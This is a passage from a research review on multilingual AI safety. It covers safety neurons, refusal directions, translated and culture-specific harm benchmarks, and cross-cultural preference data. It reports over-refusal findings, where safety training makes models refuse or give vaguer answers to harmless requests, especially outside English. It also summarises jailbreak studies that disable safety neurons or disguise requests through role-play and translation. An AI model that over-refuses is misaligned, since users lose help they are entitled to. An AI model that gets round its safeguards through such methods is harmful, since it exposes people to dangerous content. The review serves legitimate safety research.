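Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the neurons behind refusals. For each language, they used 802 harmful requests meant to get round a model's safeguards, paired with refusals, and 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers. They judged a neuron's importance by how much switching it off changed the model's output. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons that mattered most for the harmful requests and discarded any that also mattered most for the ordinary ones. They call the remaining neurons the language's safety neurons. Its shared safety neurons are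 those it has in common with English, and they make up less than 0.3% of the total.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested the models on AdvBench-x and MultiJail, two multilingual collections of harmful requests. When they switched off each language's full set of safety neurons, the average attack success rate on AdvBench-x rose from 15.6% to 41.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and from 30.2% to 67.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off equally many random neurons made little difference. Switching off only the shared neurons raised the rate in the weaker languages from 18.1% to 27.6% for Qwen and from 34.3% to 40.7% for Llama. This second effect is far smaller than the first, though the researchers describe the two as comparable. A good deal of each language's protection must therefore come from neurons it does not share with English.

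Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Bridges Safety?* that single neurons are too small a unit of analysis. They looked for connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers, which they call safety pathways. Two neurons count as connected if they tend to be active together more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if resetting the first to its usual level for harmless requests changes the second more than resetting a random neuron would.

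Masking the pathways shared with English raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 32.5% to 91.7% in the weaker languages, and Llama's from 31.4% to 52.7%. Random masking again had almost no effect. Masking all of a language's pathways raised Qwen's rate less, to 82.7%. If the shared pathways were just one part of a safety mechanism, masking the rest as well should not have lowered the rate. The experiment shows that the shared pathways matter for refusals, but describing them as a bridge between languages is probably too simple.

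To strengthen what they had found, both teams then trained the model on English refusals and translations into weaker languages. They changed only the parameters tied to English safety neurons or pathways, which made up less than 1% of the model. Zhang, Xie and colleagues reduced Llama's average rate on MultiJail from 31.5% to 2.2% across seven languages. Miao and colleagues reduced Llama's rate for Swahili on AdvBench-x from 48.6% to 1.4%.

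The improvement also reached languages left out of the training data. Miao and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 five times, omitting a different language each time, and tested each version on the omitted language. The average rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, which is good evidence that the safety training transferred across languages.

### Why English alone can make things worse

The same methods were unreliable without the translations. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained only on English data, Llama's average rate on AdvBench-x fell from 30.2% to 7.2%, but Gemma's rose from 7.8% to 42.9%. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2%. Both teams found that English-only training made Qwen3-8B less safe on MultiJail.

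Miao and colleagues offer some mathematics to explain when training in one language should help another. A gradient shows how to change a model's parameters so that its error rises fastest, and training moves them a small step in the opposite direction. If g_E is the gradient for English safety data and g_X the gradient for another language, both restricted to the parameters that the two languages share, then one training step changes the error in the other language by about

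−η(g_E · g_X + α|g_X|²),

where η is the size of the step and α is the weight given to data in the other language.

The product g_E · g_X is positive if both languages' data would push the shared parameters in roughly the same direction, in which case English training helps the other language. If they would push in opposite directions, English training makes the other language less safe. Two languages can therefore share many pathways without one protecting the other. With English data alone, α is zero and the effect on the other language depends only on this first term. Adding data in the other language brings in the second term, which always helps.

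The formula holds only for small steps, and it assumes that each language's safety depends mainly on its own pathways. It also doesn't explain Qwen's result. Miao and colleagues indirectly estimated the agreement between English and the other languages and found it positive in every case, so English-only training should have helped.

Watson's prediction depends on whether imported data improves a model's answers. Training on English refusals improved answers in all 12 European languages, at least according to automatic judges, but sometimes failed to do so in the neuron and pathway experiments. Training that included translations improved answers much more reliably. For plain harms, these results support Watson's prediction fairly well, since he never claimed that a rule could be transplanted without translation.

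It is less clear whether all the harms tested were ones that cultures agree on. Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they confined the study to "fundamental safety", such as weapons, self-harm and extreme violence, which they take to be much the same across cultures. They deliberately used translated requests, because locally written ones would also have differed from the English ones in topic and length. But in one of their examples, masking stopped the model from refusing a request involving a joke that mocked a group of people, and societies differ a good deal over such jokes. They acknowledge that building other languages' safety on English neurons risks imposing "anglocentric safety norms".

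### Languages with a weak link to English

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) made the strongest claim for transfer. It reported that a refusal direction computed from English requests also controls refusals in other languages, and that directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai transfer too. But few of the 14 languages it tested are low-resource, meaning that they have little digital text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, counts only Yoruba as clearly low-resource.

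Ivanova repeated the experiment on an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-14B, and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. For each language, the table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests and the language's resource class, a 0-to-5 rating of how much data is available for building language technology.

| Language | Native speakers | Resource class | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
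| English | 380 million | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | 92.0% |

Compliance closely follows resource class and has little to do with the number of speakers. Five languages are too few to prove much, but *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* likewise reports that several studies identify the amount of text in a model's initial training as the main obstacle to transfer.

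Ivanova then changed the model's internal state directly by adding the English refusal direction while the model processed requests. This reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect on any language, including their own.

Adding the English direction can thus make the model refuse requests in a language where it otherwise refuses almost nothing. Doing so more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, even though the directions for those languages pointed well away from the English one. It seems the model could refuse in these languages, but harmful requests seldom prompted it to.

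*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found a similar disconnect in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English requests, then rewrote them to sound natural and fit local life. The researchers could then compare the literal and localised versions of each request to check whether unfamiliar language or unfamiliar culture was the problem.

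Their main measure compares two arrows. The first is the English refusal direction, r_E. The second, r_X, runs from the average state for harmless requests in another language to the average for harmful ones. The retained component is

100% × (r_E · r_X) / (r_E · r_E).

Each score measures how far harmful requests in another language move the model's state along the English refusal direction, as a percentage of how far harmful English requests move it. A negative score means they move it the opposite way. In a middle layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, almost every score was below 10%. For the literal requests, Hausa scored −0.6% in Mistral and 1.0% in Qwen2.5. The exception was Swahili, which scored about 27% in Llama but below zero in the other two models.

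Localising the requests hardly changed the results. Within each language, the arrows for the literal and localised versions were nearly parallel, and the models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of about 1% for both. This suggests that language was the first obstacle. Culture may still matter, since models that almost never refuse the literal version could hardly refuse the localised one less often.

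Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, because they observed the models' internal states without changing them. A weak link to the English direction may cause the missing refusals, or the model's limited ability in the language may cause both. Models often split Amharic words into fragments and produced garbled Amharic text, which could distort the measurements for reasons unrelated to safety. The Hausa results also fit the theory badly. Hausa had some of the weakest links to the English direction but the highest probability of a refusal phrase, at 3.6%, against about 0.2% for each of the other three languages.

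Ivanova's interventions make the causal explanation more plausible, although they involved different languages and a different model. Adding the English direction while a model processes Hausa requests would test it directly. If refusals rose sharply, the missing link probably caused the model's failures to refuse.

These results agree with the 2024 correlation on the prediction about familiarity. A model trained on plenty of text in a language is more likely to refuse in that language what it refuses in English. But the amount of text predicts this only roughly, since Swahili's scores differed widely across three models. None of the experiments separates familiarity with a language from familiarity with the society that speaks it. That distinction would matter far more for Item B's advice about the brother's marriage than for a request about explosives.

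### What harmless requests reveal

All of these experiments count the harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the results give little evidence of whether a model still answers harmless requests. Miao and colleagues did check for over-refusal. Their training slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests for Gemma and Llama but raised them from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3-8B. They consider these rates comparable to the original models', although Qwen's rate more than tripled.

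*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured the safety gain and safety cost of refusals by comparing four widely used open models with copies that no longer refused because their refusal direction had been removed. Safety gain is the percentage of harmful requests that the modified copy answers unsafely, minus the same percentage for the original. Safety cost is how often a judge finds the modified copy's answer to a harmless request more helpful than the original's.

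To measure how often models refuse harmless requests, they drew 100 requests from each of three sets that sound dangerous but are harmless, and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. With the English originals, that makes 1,800 test cases. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade the answers, and its grades agreed substantially with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese.

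Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages consistently pay more than English speakers, and that speakers of most of these languages are also less protected. Their detailed figures are more mixed. The last two columns below count how many of the five languages had worse results than English.

| Model | Average extra cost outside English | Higher cost | Higher cost and smaller gain |
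|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +19.3 points | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | +10.9 points | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +0.6 points | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 | −10.3 points | 0 | 0 |

The drawbacks of safety training were greater than in English in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and language. In nine of those, the safety gain was also smaller, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. However, the gain was often only slightly smaller. With Gemma 3, the shortfalls were one or two points, compared with a gain of 78 points in English.

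"Cost" is also a slightly misleading name, because it describes a shrinking of the original Gemma 3's advantage over the stripped copy outside English. The judge preferred the stripped copy's answers only 17.5% of the time in English and 38.6% in Thai, so the original was ahead in both languages, but by much less in Thai.

Removing the refusal direction could have harmed the copies in other ways, more in some languages than in others. To check, Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with everyday requests that should not trigger a safety mechanism. The gap between English and the other languages fell to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and vanished for Qwen2.5. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how the models handle requests that sound dangerous.

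Outright refusals explain only part of the loss in helpfulness. They account for most of it on the hardest of the three sets, where the requests come closest to being harmful. On the other two, the original and the stripped copy refused almost equally often, but the original's answers could still be vaguer or less complete. A Thai speaker asking a harmless question about medicines might get a polite answer that leaves out the useful part, and this would not count as a refusal.

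Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's small penalty outside English to safety mechanisms that fail to engage. That may be right for Korean, where the original model answered 10.2% of harmful requests unsafely, against 6.7% in English. It is a poor explanation for Thai, where the rate was the same as in English, or for Chinese, where it was lower. Some models are less safe in English than in other languages.

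### Are these Teubner's side effects?

The greater downside outside English looks like the unintended disturbance that Teubner's theory predicts from imported data. But the developers of these four models have not published their safety data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was imported.

Yoon and colleagues ran one experiment in which the source of the safety data is known. They trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.6% on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The English safety data made answers less helpful in English, but apparently not in the other four languages. If over-refusal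 is the side effect to look for, this result goes against Teubner, although the released Qwen3 model also had the smallest side effects outside English of any model family.

The 12-language refusal experiment provides better evidence for him. After English-only training, the share of answers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, though nothing in the data was meant to teach the model which language to use. Training it on refusals in the user's own language often did more to keep it answering in that language. This is close to the comparison with native data needed to test the prediction, although machines wrote all the examples.

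Teubner had in mind courts and businesses reacting to a foreign rule, which is a much more complex case than a Slovenian speaker getting an answer in the wrong language. Wrong-language answers may also be a problem only for small models, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered in the user's language almost every time, whichever languages it had been trained on.

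## Whether a translated safety example keeps its meaning

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Thai may refuse different requests in each language, and the overall rates would not show the difference. Legrand's claim is about every rule, so testing it requires tracking individual items from one language to another.

A translated safety dataset can fail a receiving society in three ways. The translator may get the words wrong. The words may be right but mean something else to their new readers. Or the dataset may omit a harm that matters locally because nobody in the source society wrote an item about it.

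### Items that shift

Exam boards faced this problem long before AI developers did. Suppose a board translates a maths exam from English into French. English-speaking and French-speaking pupils of equal ability do equally well on every question except one, which the French speakers usually get wrong. That question shows differential item functioning, which means that groups of equal ability perform differently on the same item. The cause might be a clumsy translation or a reference that only one group understands.

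Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such items in tests for language models. They ran about 100 models on 250 maths problems in 11 languages. After they adjusted for some languages being harder for the models overall, on average 48.3% of the problems they checked were still noticeably harder or easier than in English. For Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to the humanities, the figure was 31.8%.

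Science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty across languages somewhat better than other subjects did, scoring 0.65 against 0.56 on a scale where 1 means that every language ranks the questions identically. That fits the idea of coupling. But nearly half of the maths problems shifted too, even though arithmetic depends very little on local customs. A shift alone therefore doesn't show that culture has changed what an item means. The models were also all fairly small, and small models may do badly on particular wordings.

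Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied the same idea to harmful requests. They estimate the probability that a model answers a request safely as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula, but here a model competes against a request instead of one answer against another. The symbols stand for the following:

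- θ is the model's general ability to answer safely.
- δ adjusts that ability for the language. It is positive if the model is safer in that language than in English.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder requests in general are in the other language.
- τ is how much harder this one request is in that language, once the formula has allowed for everything else.
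- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so τ measures how far an item's difficulty moves when it leaves English.

Take a model of average ability in the study, with θ = 0.92, and set δ = 0 and α = 1. Give it a request that most models refuse, with an illustrative β of −2. In English the model answers unsafely about 5.1% of the time. Now translate the request into a slightly harder language, with γ = 0.2. Well-translated items in the study had an average τ of 0.125, which gives

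P(safe) = σ(0.92 − (−2 + 0.2 + 0.125)) = σ(2.595) ≈ 0.931,

or about 6.9% unsafe answers. Badly translated items had an average τ of 0.582, which raises the figure to about 10.5%. The rise in τ multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 1.6. The real items had an average α of 2.72, and at that value the same rise would multiply the odds by about 3.5.

### 1.9 million answers

The requests came from MultiJail, a collection of 315 harmful requests in English with human translations into nine languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and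 on a sample its grades matched one human grader's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

A few models in the last section were less safe in English than in other languages. Here, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok's answers were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models followed the more familiar pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 cases are not independent, but the proportion hardly changed when the researchers kept one configuration per model (six of 16).

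The researchers checked four languages to see whether Grok had seemed safe in Bengali only because it had not understood the question. Misunderstanding explained about 2% of Grok's answers, far too few to account for the gap. Newer models have since appeared, so the rates may no longer hold.

Another possible explanation is that people wrote the requests in English, and a harmful request works best in the language it was written in. Zhang, Patel and colleagues doubt this, because every model received the same requests and only some model families did worst in English. But the explanation may hold for attacks that rely on a disguise. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested requests about weapons, terrorism and serious crime, many of which experts had wrapped in role-play or other tricks, and found that models consistently gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English.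 Without the tricks, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe in Korean than in English. Apparently, at least some of the tricks worked less well after translation.

### Wrong words

Three native speakers, one each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali, rated a total of 945 MultiJail translations. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66, a lot for a dataset that researchers use as a standard test.

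The Bengali translation turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. That question's τ was 8.2, one of the highest in the study, and 57% of the Bengali answers counted as unsafe. A question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Some of the answers counted as unsafe may therefore have been answers to a much milder question.

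Such mistakes would do different damage in training. A safety dataset that pairs a question about warming up a car with a refusal teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. A mistranslated item that looks like a gap in protection when researchers test with it can therefore cause over-refusal when developers train on it.

Even so, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Good and bad translations had very different averages, but bad ones were rare, so most of the variation was among correctly translated items. Bad translations mattered mainly at the extremes. Six of the 50 most extreme items in the three languages were severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

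Mistranslated words belong at the mechanical end of Kahn-Freund's scale, because a competent translator can fix them. These errors don't support Legrand's claim, which is about faithful translations.

### Right words, changed meaning

The better evidence for his view is the items that shifted even though the translation was perfect. Zhang, Patel and colleagues picked 30 of these with extreme values of τ and asked the native speakers what might explain the shift. For 12 of them, the speakers pointed to a cultural or conceptual gap. Some requests involved things foreign to the receiving society, such as an American social security number or fleeing the FBI. The Thai speaker thought that a request for the home address of a partner in an American investment firm would not easily strike Thai readers as dangerous. In five of the 12 cases, the framing had shifted, so the same request came across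 as less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English.

This looks very much like what Legrand describes, but the evidence is thin. The speakers examined only outliers, so nobody knows how often they would have found a cultural gap in an item that had not shifted. They also offered no cultural explanation for the other 18 outliers. The researchers treat culture only as a plausible contributor to the outliers.

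The shifts themselves are real. Adding τ to the formula raised its score for predicting answers the researchers had held back from 0.888 to 0.940, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This weakens the earlier objection to Legrand that one model is a single reader, because the model can evidently treat a request differently in two languages even when the translator has made no mistake.

Coupling suggests that items about discrimination or hate should shift most, because societies differ most on them. The researchers report nearly the reverse. Among the 100 largest shifts, theft had the highest average τ, at 4.02, and discrimination had one of the lower ones, at 2.17. But at least seven of theft's 18 entries were the hot-wiring question, each in a different language. Without those seven, theft's average falls to about 2.1, and the contrast disappears. Weapons still averaged 2.70, and one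 of the largest shifts overall was in a Swahili question about mailing anthrax. Items as plain as Item A, the request for help with a bomb, can evidently shift too, although no Swahili speaker checked the translation of the anthrax question.

The method cannot fully test Legrand's claim. The researchers needed some items as fixed points to separate an item's own shift from the general effect of a language. A standard procedure found none that were both informative and steady across all ten languages, which Legrand might have predicted. They instead used the 40 items that seemed to shift least and assumed that these barely shifted. They also designed the estimation to pull τ towards zero for every item unless the data strongly supported a nonzero value. If translation had changed every item by the same amount, the whole change would have appeared in γ, and τ would have been zero for every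 item.

These items were tests for finished models, so someone would still have to train a model on the shifted items to find out whether it learns something different from them.

Lee and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of language from that of society. They took 670 requests that mention particular places or institutions and prepared four versions of each, pairing English or Korean with a setting in the United States or South Korea. A question about Groom Lake, an American military site, became one about the Anheung Test Site. Switching from English to Korean consistently reduced harmful answers, but the effect of the setting depended on the model. For some models, moving the scenario to South Korea reversed part of that reduction.

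Lee and colleagues report that another project, CAGE, found higher success for attacks adapted to Korea than for direct translations. The two studies used different kinds of request and scored the answers differently, so both findings may be right. In either case, a test that only translates American scenarios would give a poor estimate of how a model responds to Korean ones.

### Harms with nothing to translate

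*All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the ten-language dataset XSafety, warns that its translated sentences "may not represent the harm in those cultures". Part of the problem is that translated datasets can omit local harms. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people. Someone writing safety examples in English might warn against drinking bleach but would have no reason to think of those products.

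In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) compares such omissions to a fault in pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The devices passed their tests, and doctors used them for decades before a study reported that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients. Gaikwad argues that searching a fixed list of harms more thoroughly will not reveal a missing entry, so someone who knows the place has to notice it.

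That argument is persuasive, but Gaikwad's experiment does not test it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but gave 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translations of those requests into five languages. Since every request came from the same English list, the result shows weaker protection against known harms.

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write the harmful prompts in the Aya red-teaming dataset and label each one "global" or "local". A global prompt is one that people everywhere recognise as harmful, such as a question about how to kill oneself with a household product. A local prompt takes some knowledge of a culture or its history to understand. One Filipino example is a question about why the Badjao should not receive an education, which is much uglier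 to a reader who knows that the Philippine school system has left out this indigenous group.

The annotators labelled 34% of the 7,419 prompts local. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, and was 42% in English. Annotators chose what to write about, so these figures do not measure how many harms are local in each society. But the English figure shows that an English dataset can contain many local harms, which a developer who translates it will carry into the new language.

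Aakanksha and colleagues then trained a model on each kind of harm separately. They used 100 of the human prompts per language as seeds, had another model write variations, and tested the trained models in the same six languages. In their most successful setup, training only on local harms, the kind more tied to one society, worked better than training only on global harms, even on global prompts. It cut harmful answers to local prompts by 71.1% and to global prompts by 77.8%, compared with 59.3% and 66.2% for training only on global harms.

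This counts against the view that local items carry over badly. However, the training data contained local harms from every society in the test, so the experiment does not show that training on a Hindi item protects Russian users. GPT-4 graded the answers, and it was more lenient than native speakers. In a sample of the main trained model's answers, GPT-4 judged 14.4% harmful, while native speakers judged 30.5% harmful. In French, harmful answers to local prompts increased after the main training run, which included both kinds of harm.

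LinguaSafe, a 2025 benchmark, mixes translated, adapted and natively written requests in 12 languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues object that only a fraction of its requests are native and that these have no counterparts in the other languages. This drawback is hard to avoid because researchers can measure τ only if an item exists in two languages, and an item about a purely local harm has no natural equivalent elsewhere.

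Another approach is to start from the law. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its categories of harm from 17 regional sources of AI regulation and uses them to build 51,000 items, 31,000 of which are for training. It treats Canadian French separately from other French, which is sensible when the rules depend on jurisdiction. Regulations are public and specific, but they cover only what officials prohibit, and much of what people find harmful or offensive is legal.

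### Each country's own harms

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison between countries. It has 5,500 test cases for ten countries, written in each country's main language. The test cases for every country cover the same 25 categories of harm, such as telephone fraud and election disinformation, plus 25 specific to that country. A language model searched the web for local candidates, a second model screened them, and two native speakers ranked what was left.

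One of the Korean categories is fraud involving jeonse, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit. In a typical request, the user asks how to forge a property register so that a building appears to have no mortgages. Translating English requests would not produce this example, because the scam depends on a Korean way of renting.

The researchers disguised each request in several ways and kept only disguises that had worked on one of three trial models, so high success rates partly reflect this selection. They then ran a separate test of cultural sensitivity. Each scenario is an innocent request with a hidden mistake, such as a plan to thank someone in France with chrysanthemums, which are associated with death there. A model passes if it points out the mistake. The table gives the averages for ten leading models.

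| Country | Attacks that succeeded | Sensitivities noticed |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 57.0% | 44.1% |
| South Korea | 52.8% | 59.8% |
| Spain | 48.3% | 47.2% |
| Japan | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Germany | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| France | 43.6% | 46.1% |
| India | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| Turkey | 39.1% | 38.5% |
| Indonesia | 38.7% | 52.9% |
| United States | 34.5% | 69.5% |

The models did best on both tests in the United States, but the results of the two tests were otherwise largely unrelated. South Korea, for example, ranked second for cultural sensitivity but had the second-highest rate of successful attacks.

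Results differed far more between models than between countries. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% of the time against Mistral Large 3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most cultural mistakes, 76.1%, but 43.4% of the attacks against it succeeded. For some models, the success rate also varied widely by country. Grok 4.20's was 3.1% for the American attacks and 48.2% for the Spanish ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 4.0% in the United States and 21.1% in the Emirates.

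Surprisingly, attacks succeeded only slightly more often in the country-specific categories (45.3%) than in the shared ones (44.2%). Choi and colleagues note that they also put local banks and apps in the shared requests, which would narrow the gap. Still, a model does not seem to need an example about jeonse to refuse help with jeonse fraud, presumably because it can apply what it has learned about fraud and forgery in general.

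Among legal positions, the mirror theory that Watson attacked best matches the case of a missing item. It holds that a foreign code will lack rules that local life requires. Watson would answer that lawyers stretch the rules they have, as French judges did with Article 1384. The small gap in refusals between local and shared harms supports Watson's view, although the developers may have trained on local examples that outsiders cannot see.

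The cultural test supports the mirror theory more strongly, because general rules help little there. A model can't work out from a lesson about politeness that chrysanthemums are a bad present in France or that throwing away bread causes offence in Turkey. Models noticed the fewest mistakes about symbols and gifts (31.5%) and the most about local laws (56.3%), which governments write down.

Missing knowledge explains only part of the models' failures. When Choi and colleagues asked about the same sensitivities directly, the models recognised 83.2% of them, compared with 49.9% when the mistake was a detail in a longer request. Grok's rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. The longer requests were also harder in other ways, but the models clearly failed to use much of what they could recognise when asked directly.

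Local models did no better. The researchers tested 27 that companies and institutes had built for particular countries. The best, South Korea's EXAONE, detected 30.0% of the mistakes, and several detected none. A few looked safe because they could barely produce a usable reply. Only 8.0% of the attacks on France's small CroissantLLM succeeded, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent.

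Across seven countries, the leading models detected an average of 47.5% of the mistakes whether people wrote in English or in the local language. They did slightly better in the local language for the three European countries and in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. A perfect translation would therefore have done little to help them detect the problem with the chrysanthemums.

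## Whether people in different societies prefer the same answers

A model can learn from a guidebook that chrysanthemums are a bad present in France, but no guidebook contains the right answer to Item B, the question about the brother whose parents oppose his marriage. Developers have to ask people which answer they prefer. Kahn-Freund and Teubner both give reason to expect that these preferences will be harder to reuse across societies than data about bombs or forged documents.

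### What 15,000 people chose

Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta ran a survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that matched the adult population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four answers to each. Professionals translated the English originals into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, leaving out a few that would make little sense abroad. About half of the Indian participants chose to read in English.

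Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote all four answers. One was its ordinary reply, and the other three expressed different values. For 70% of the requests, those three represented the two ends and the middle of one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, parental authority and national pride, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and having a say in decisions. Traditional or survival-oriented answers scored 0, balanced answers scored 0.5, and secular-rational or self-expression answers scored 1. A person's score on each scale was the average score of the answers they chose.

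People's scores varied widely within every country, and the five countries' distributions looked similar. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o place the replies on the scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both scales. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

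The contrast between varied people and uniform models is probably overstated. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary reply, which Americans did 61% of the time. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two scales. If these were split evenly, an American's score on each scale was based on only about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers would often score far from the middle. The scores of a whole country of such people would form a single hump centred on "balanced", which is roughly what the researchers found everywhere. Chance affects the models' scores much less, because each one averages replies to all the requests.

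This doesn't mean people chose at random. In a smaller exploratory study, about 200 people in each country could write the answers they would have liked, and the same two scales stood out in what they wrote. But nobody can tell from the spread of scores alone how much of it reflects lasting differences between people.

The choices that the main analysis left out suggest a difference between countries. The ordinary reply from Llama, an American company's model, won 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. Values may explain this, since the ordinary replies leaned heavily towards self-expression, but Indians may also have disliked the style of the replies or the quality of the Hindi. Comparing Indians who read in English with those who read in Hindi could begin to separate these explanations, although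 the two groups probably differ in other ways.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that the two scales explain little of the variation between countries for everyday requests. They suspect the requests were too ordinary, because Inglehart and Welzel derived the scales from questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride. The survey is therefore a weak test of Kahn-Freund's theory, since organised groups seldom campaign over everyday matters such as productivity tips.

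### Answers that nobody offered

Developers usually get the answers for a preference dataset by running one or more models several times with some randomness. Zhang, Milli and colleagues checked what annotators would see if developers did this for the survey's requests. In their summary, 60 to 80% of sets of four answers contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Their averages across models are slightly worse for traditional answers, which appeared in only 15% of sets, while survival-oriented answers appeared in 30%. More randomness did not reliably help, because it can change the wording of an answer without changing the values behind it.

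This is a serious problem for re-annotation because it can make two societies seem to agree more than they do. If all four replies to a bereaved user are secular, a religious annotator has to pick the least unsatisfactory one, and the dataset will record that choice as a preference. Someone who compared the two societies' labels might wrongly count the result in Watson's favour.

The researchers also tested what a model can learn from such sets. They took the prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset with 1,500 annotators and answers from 21 models, and had a machine judge mark the most traditional answer in each set as preferred. They did the same for the other three kinds of values, then trained two Llama models on the results. Training on PRISM's original answers barely moved the models towards the intended values. When a judge compared the trained models with their untuned versions,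 the trained ones won little more than half the time. The answers in PRISM varied too little because the 21 models all tended to express the same values.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without saying which values, instead of sampling four answers separately. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned on these sets beat the originals about 70 to 90% of the time. The models could evidently already express the missing values, much as they could recognise a cultural mistake when asked about it directly.

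Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons collected with this method. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary reply. The 3,603 annotators made two-thirds of their comparisons in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement on a single prompt instead of inferring it from averages.

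The diversity of the answers still depends on the model that generates them. For Item B, it might produce one answer favouring independence and another favouring obedience, but none suggesting that an uncle speak to the parents. If most families in the receiving society would choose that option, the dataset will miss their preference, and neither scale will show that it is missing. Letting people write their own answers, as in the exploratory study, works better, but would be expensive for hundreds of thousands of items.

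### Pooling two countries

Good answers to choose from do not settle how to combine the choices. Suppose that 80% of people in country X and 30% in country Y prefer answer 1 to answer 2. A developer collects equal numbers of judgments from both countries and fits one reward model that cannot tell them apart. Overall, 55% of the judgments favour answer 1, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward advantage of

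ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

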